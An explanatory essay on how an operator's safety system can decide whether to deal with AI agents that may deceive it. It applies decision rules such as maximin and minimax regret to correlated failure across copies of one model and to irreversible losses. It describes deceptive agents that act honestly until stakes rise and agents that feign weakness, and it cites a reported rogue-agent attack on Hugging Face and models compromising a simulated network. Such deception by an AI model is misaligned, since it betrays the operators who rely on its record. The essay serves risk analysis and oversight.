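Higher stakes lower the threshold, and they also increase the evidence an operator needs. The table keeps g at 5.

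| Loss from deception | Break-even probability | Honest deals in a row needed as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 14 |
| 495 | 1% | 299 |
| 4,995 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

The last column shows the smallest number of consecutive honest deals that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the break-even rate of deception. This assumes that every deal carries the same independent risk. A spending limit that cut the loss from 20 to 5 would reduce the necessary run from 14 deals to 5.

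Only the ratio of L to g affects the threshold, so multiplying both by a million leaves it at 20%. If losing 20 million would bankrupt an operator, L should include the harm from bankruptcy as well as the money lost.

### When nobody knows the probability

A newly released agent may have no record, so p could be anything from 0 to 1. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when p is unknown.

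Maximin compares only the worst result of each option, which is 0 for refusing and −20 for dealing, so the system refuses. It would still refuse if an honest deal gained a million and a deceptive one lost 1.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, a rule that accounts for missed opportunities. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in hindsight. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

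| | Payoff if honest | Regret if honest | Payoff if deceptive | Regret if deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 5 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The largest regret is 20 for dealing and 5 for refusing, so the system refuses. It would deal if g were larger than L, which is the same rule as maximising expected value when p is 50%. In this choice, an operator who uses minimax regret acts as if honesty and deception were equally likely. If the system can randomise, it can reduce its largest expected regret to 4 by dealing 20% of the time.

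A counterpart could exploit this rule. Suppose it also offers a much bigger deal, which gains 26 if the counterpart is honest and loses 100 if it isn't. The best result with an honest counterpart is now 26, so the largest regret rises to 26 for refusing but only to 21 for the original deal. A system that doesn't randomise would now accept the original deal, although that deal hasn't changed. A deceiver could make a huge offer that it expects the system to turn down, to get a smaller one accepted. Maximin and expected value score each option separately, so the extra offer would not change their ranking of the other two.

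The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing optimism with pessimism. The operator gives a weight α to the best result and 1 − α to the worst, so a deal scores

5α − 20(1 − α) = 25α − 20,

and the system deals only if α is above 0.8. With two possible results, this is the same calculation as expected value with p = 1 − α. But α describes the operator's attitude, so no observation can show that it is wrong.

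The Hurwicz criterion also leaves out every result between the best and the worst. Suppose some counterparts are merely careless, and the system loses 1 when it deals with them. If 50% of counterparts are honest, 48% careless and 2% deceptive, a deal gains 1.62 on average. If 5% are honest, 93% careless and 2% deceptive, it loses 1.08 on average, but the Hurwicz score is the same because the best and worst results haven't changed.

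Even rough knowledge of p can change the decision. If the operator can establish that p is between 5% and 30%, the expected value of a deal is between −2.5 and 3.75, and the same rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | p could be anything | p is between 5% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimax regret, without randomising | Refuse | Deal |
| Hurwicz | Deal if α is above 0.8 | Deal if α is above 0.4 |
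| Expected value at the midpoint | Refuse (−7.5) | Deal (+0.63) |

Using the midpoint is itself an assumption. For an agent that nobody has observed, 50% is no better supported than 2%.

### A thousand deals with one model

The break-even rule treats each deal separately, but agents built on the same model may all fail together. Suppose a safety system makes 1,000 deals, each with a 2% chance of deception. Its average total gain is

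1,000 × (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 20) = 4,500.

If the counterparts are independent, about 20 of them will be deceptive and the total gain will almost always be between 4,200 and 4,800. The total would be a loss only if more than 200 were deceptive, which is practically impossible. If the counterparts are all copies of one model, and that model is either honest or deceptive everywhere, the system has a 98% chance of gaining 5,000 and a 2% chance of losing 20,000. The average is still 4,500, so an operator who looked only at the average would miss the risk of a large loss.

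Most groups of agents will fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two counterparts' behaviour, n deals spread the risk only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent deals would. With 1,000 deals and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about 10.

Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make similar choices. When 30 of them started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

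Choosing the same name is weak evidence that agents would deceive together. A repeated prisoner's dilemma provides stronger evidence, because the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. But they could talk to one another, so the shared model may not be the only reason they acted alike. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents will have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models, but still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

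An operator can reduce this risk by dealing with agents built on different models. Suppose the 1,000 deals are spread evenly over five unrelated models, each with a 2% chance of being deceptive. The chance that at least one is deceptive rises to 9.6%, but a single deceptive model would cause a loss of 4,000, which the other four's earnings would exactly offset. The system loses money overall only if two or more are deceptive, which has a probability of about 0.4%. Models from different companies may still be related if the companies trained them on similar data.

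A shared model can even be an advantage if the safety system learns quickly, because one deception is a warning about every copy. A system that dealt with the copies one at a time and noticed any deception at once could stop after losing 20. Its average gain would be about 4,900, compared with 4,500 from independent counterparts. If it noticed only after all 1,000 deals, it could still lose 20,000.

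### When repetition helps

Small losses can be worth risking for what the system learns from them. At p = 30%, a single deal loses 2.5 on average. But suppose there will be n deals with the same counterpart, and a deceptive one would reveal itself in the first. The system can then try one deal and continue only if the counterpart is honest, for an average gain of

0.7 × 5n − 0.3 × 20 = 3.5n − 6.

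This is positive if there are at least two deals. With n deals, the threshold rises from g / (g + L) to ng / (ng + L), which is 71% for ten deals.

Repetition can also give the counterpart a reason to be honest. Suppose it earns 5 from each honest deal, or 20 from a deception that ends the relationship. Honesty is at least as profitable if the counterpart expects four or more deals on average, including the current one, and can't tell which will be the last. An agent that can return under a new name has much less to lose by cheating.

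These benefits depend on the deceiver acting early or caring about future deals. A patient deceiver can behave honestly until a deal is valuable enough. Suppose the safety system starts with a 30% probability that an agent is deceptive, then sees it complete nine honest deals. If a deceptive agent would have cheated half the time, that probability falls below 0.1%. If a deceptive agent would have waited, the probability stays at 30%, because an honest agent would have produced the same record.

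A deceiver that waits to strike does little harm if the stakes stay the same. If it strikes in the tenth deal, the system loses 20 after gaining 45. The danger is greater if the system treats the good record as a reason to risk more. If the tenth deal put 2,000 at risk, the earlier gains would cover only about 2% of the loss. A counterpart that feigns weakness can exploit the system in the same way if the system relaxes its defences as it grows more confident. Risking only past winnings would prevent a large net loss, but the system would have to pass up large deals with honest agents for a long time.

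### Losses that nobody can reverse

After a small loss, a safety system can change its policy and carry on. It can't do that after a counterpart has published a secret or destroyed the only copy of some data. If each deal has a probability p of causing such a disaster, the probability of at least one in n independent deals is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 0.1% risk of harm per deal becomes a 63% chance of at least one harmful deal over 1,000 deals. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per deal would have to be about 1 in 100,000. By the standard in the earlier table, an operator would need about 300,000 harmless deals to establish a risk that low.

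When a loss would be permanent, waiting can be better even if the deal passes the break-even test, because that test only compares dealing now with never dealing. At p = 15%, with the original payoffs, a deal gains 1.25 on average. Suppose the operator could investigate first, and the delay reduced the gain from an honest deal from 5 to 4. If the investigation always exposed a deceiver, the average gain would be 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. If it never did, the operator would learn nothing and gain less from an honest deal. When losses are small and reversible, the operator may lose the least by making the deal to find out whether the other agent is honest.

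An operator can sometimes make an otherwise permanent loss reversible, for example by keeping a backup that the counterpart cannot reach. Restoring a deleted working copy would then take a few hours, though a backup does not help with a leaked secret.

### How quickly an estimate of ability goes out of date

The probability of harm depends on a counterpart's goals and capabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would attack if it could, but tests suggest that its attacks would always fail. The probability of a successful attack is then zero. If an update made its attacks always succeed, the probability would rise to 10% even though the agent's goals hadn't changed. If dealing with the agent brings a gain of 5 when there is no successful attack and a loss of 100 when there is one, it is worthwhile only when the probability of a successful attack is below about 4.8%, so it would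 no longer be worthwhile after the update.

The UK AI Security Institute measured a jump of this kind on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In earlier tests the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this network had none. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs and the typical time and cost.

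| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out in July, and the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. An operator who relied on Sol's results would have been badly wrong about its successors within a few months.

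Some test conditions made the attacks easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave the models more initial internal access than the institute intended. But the models had no login details and no internet connection. The network was smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures did not prove it lacked the ability.

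Other tests show a more gradual improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

With an all-or-nothing score, steady progress can go unnoticed and then look sudden. The attack on the institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. If each step had to work the first time, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete the whole attack only 3% of the time, while one that succeeded at 99% would complete it 72% of the time. Counting completed steps gives an earlier warning. In UK AISI's results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

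An operator could try to correct an old estimate for its age. UK AISI measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The operator would multiply a six-month-old measurement by 1.7 at the slower rate and by 2.4 at the faster rate. Newer models then exceeded the projections, so even the larger correction would have been too small.

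An operator who plans with a forecast of the counterpart's ability needs to retest whenever the counterpart's model changes, but may not hear about the change. The loss limit of an ε-safe strategy lasts longer, but it fails if the new model can do something the operator never listed.
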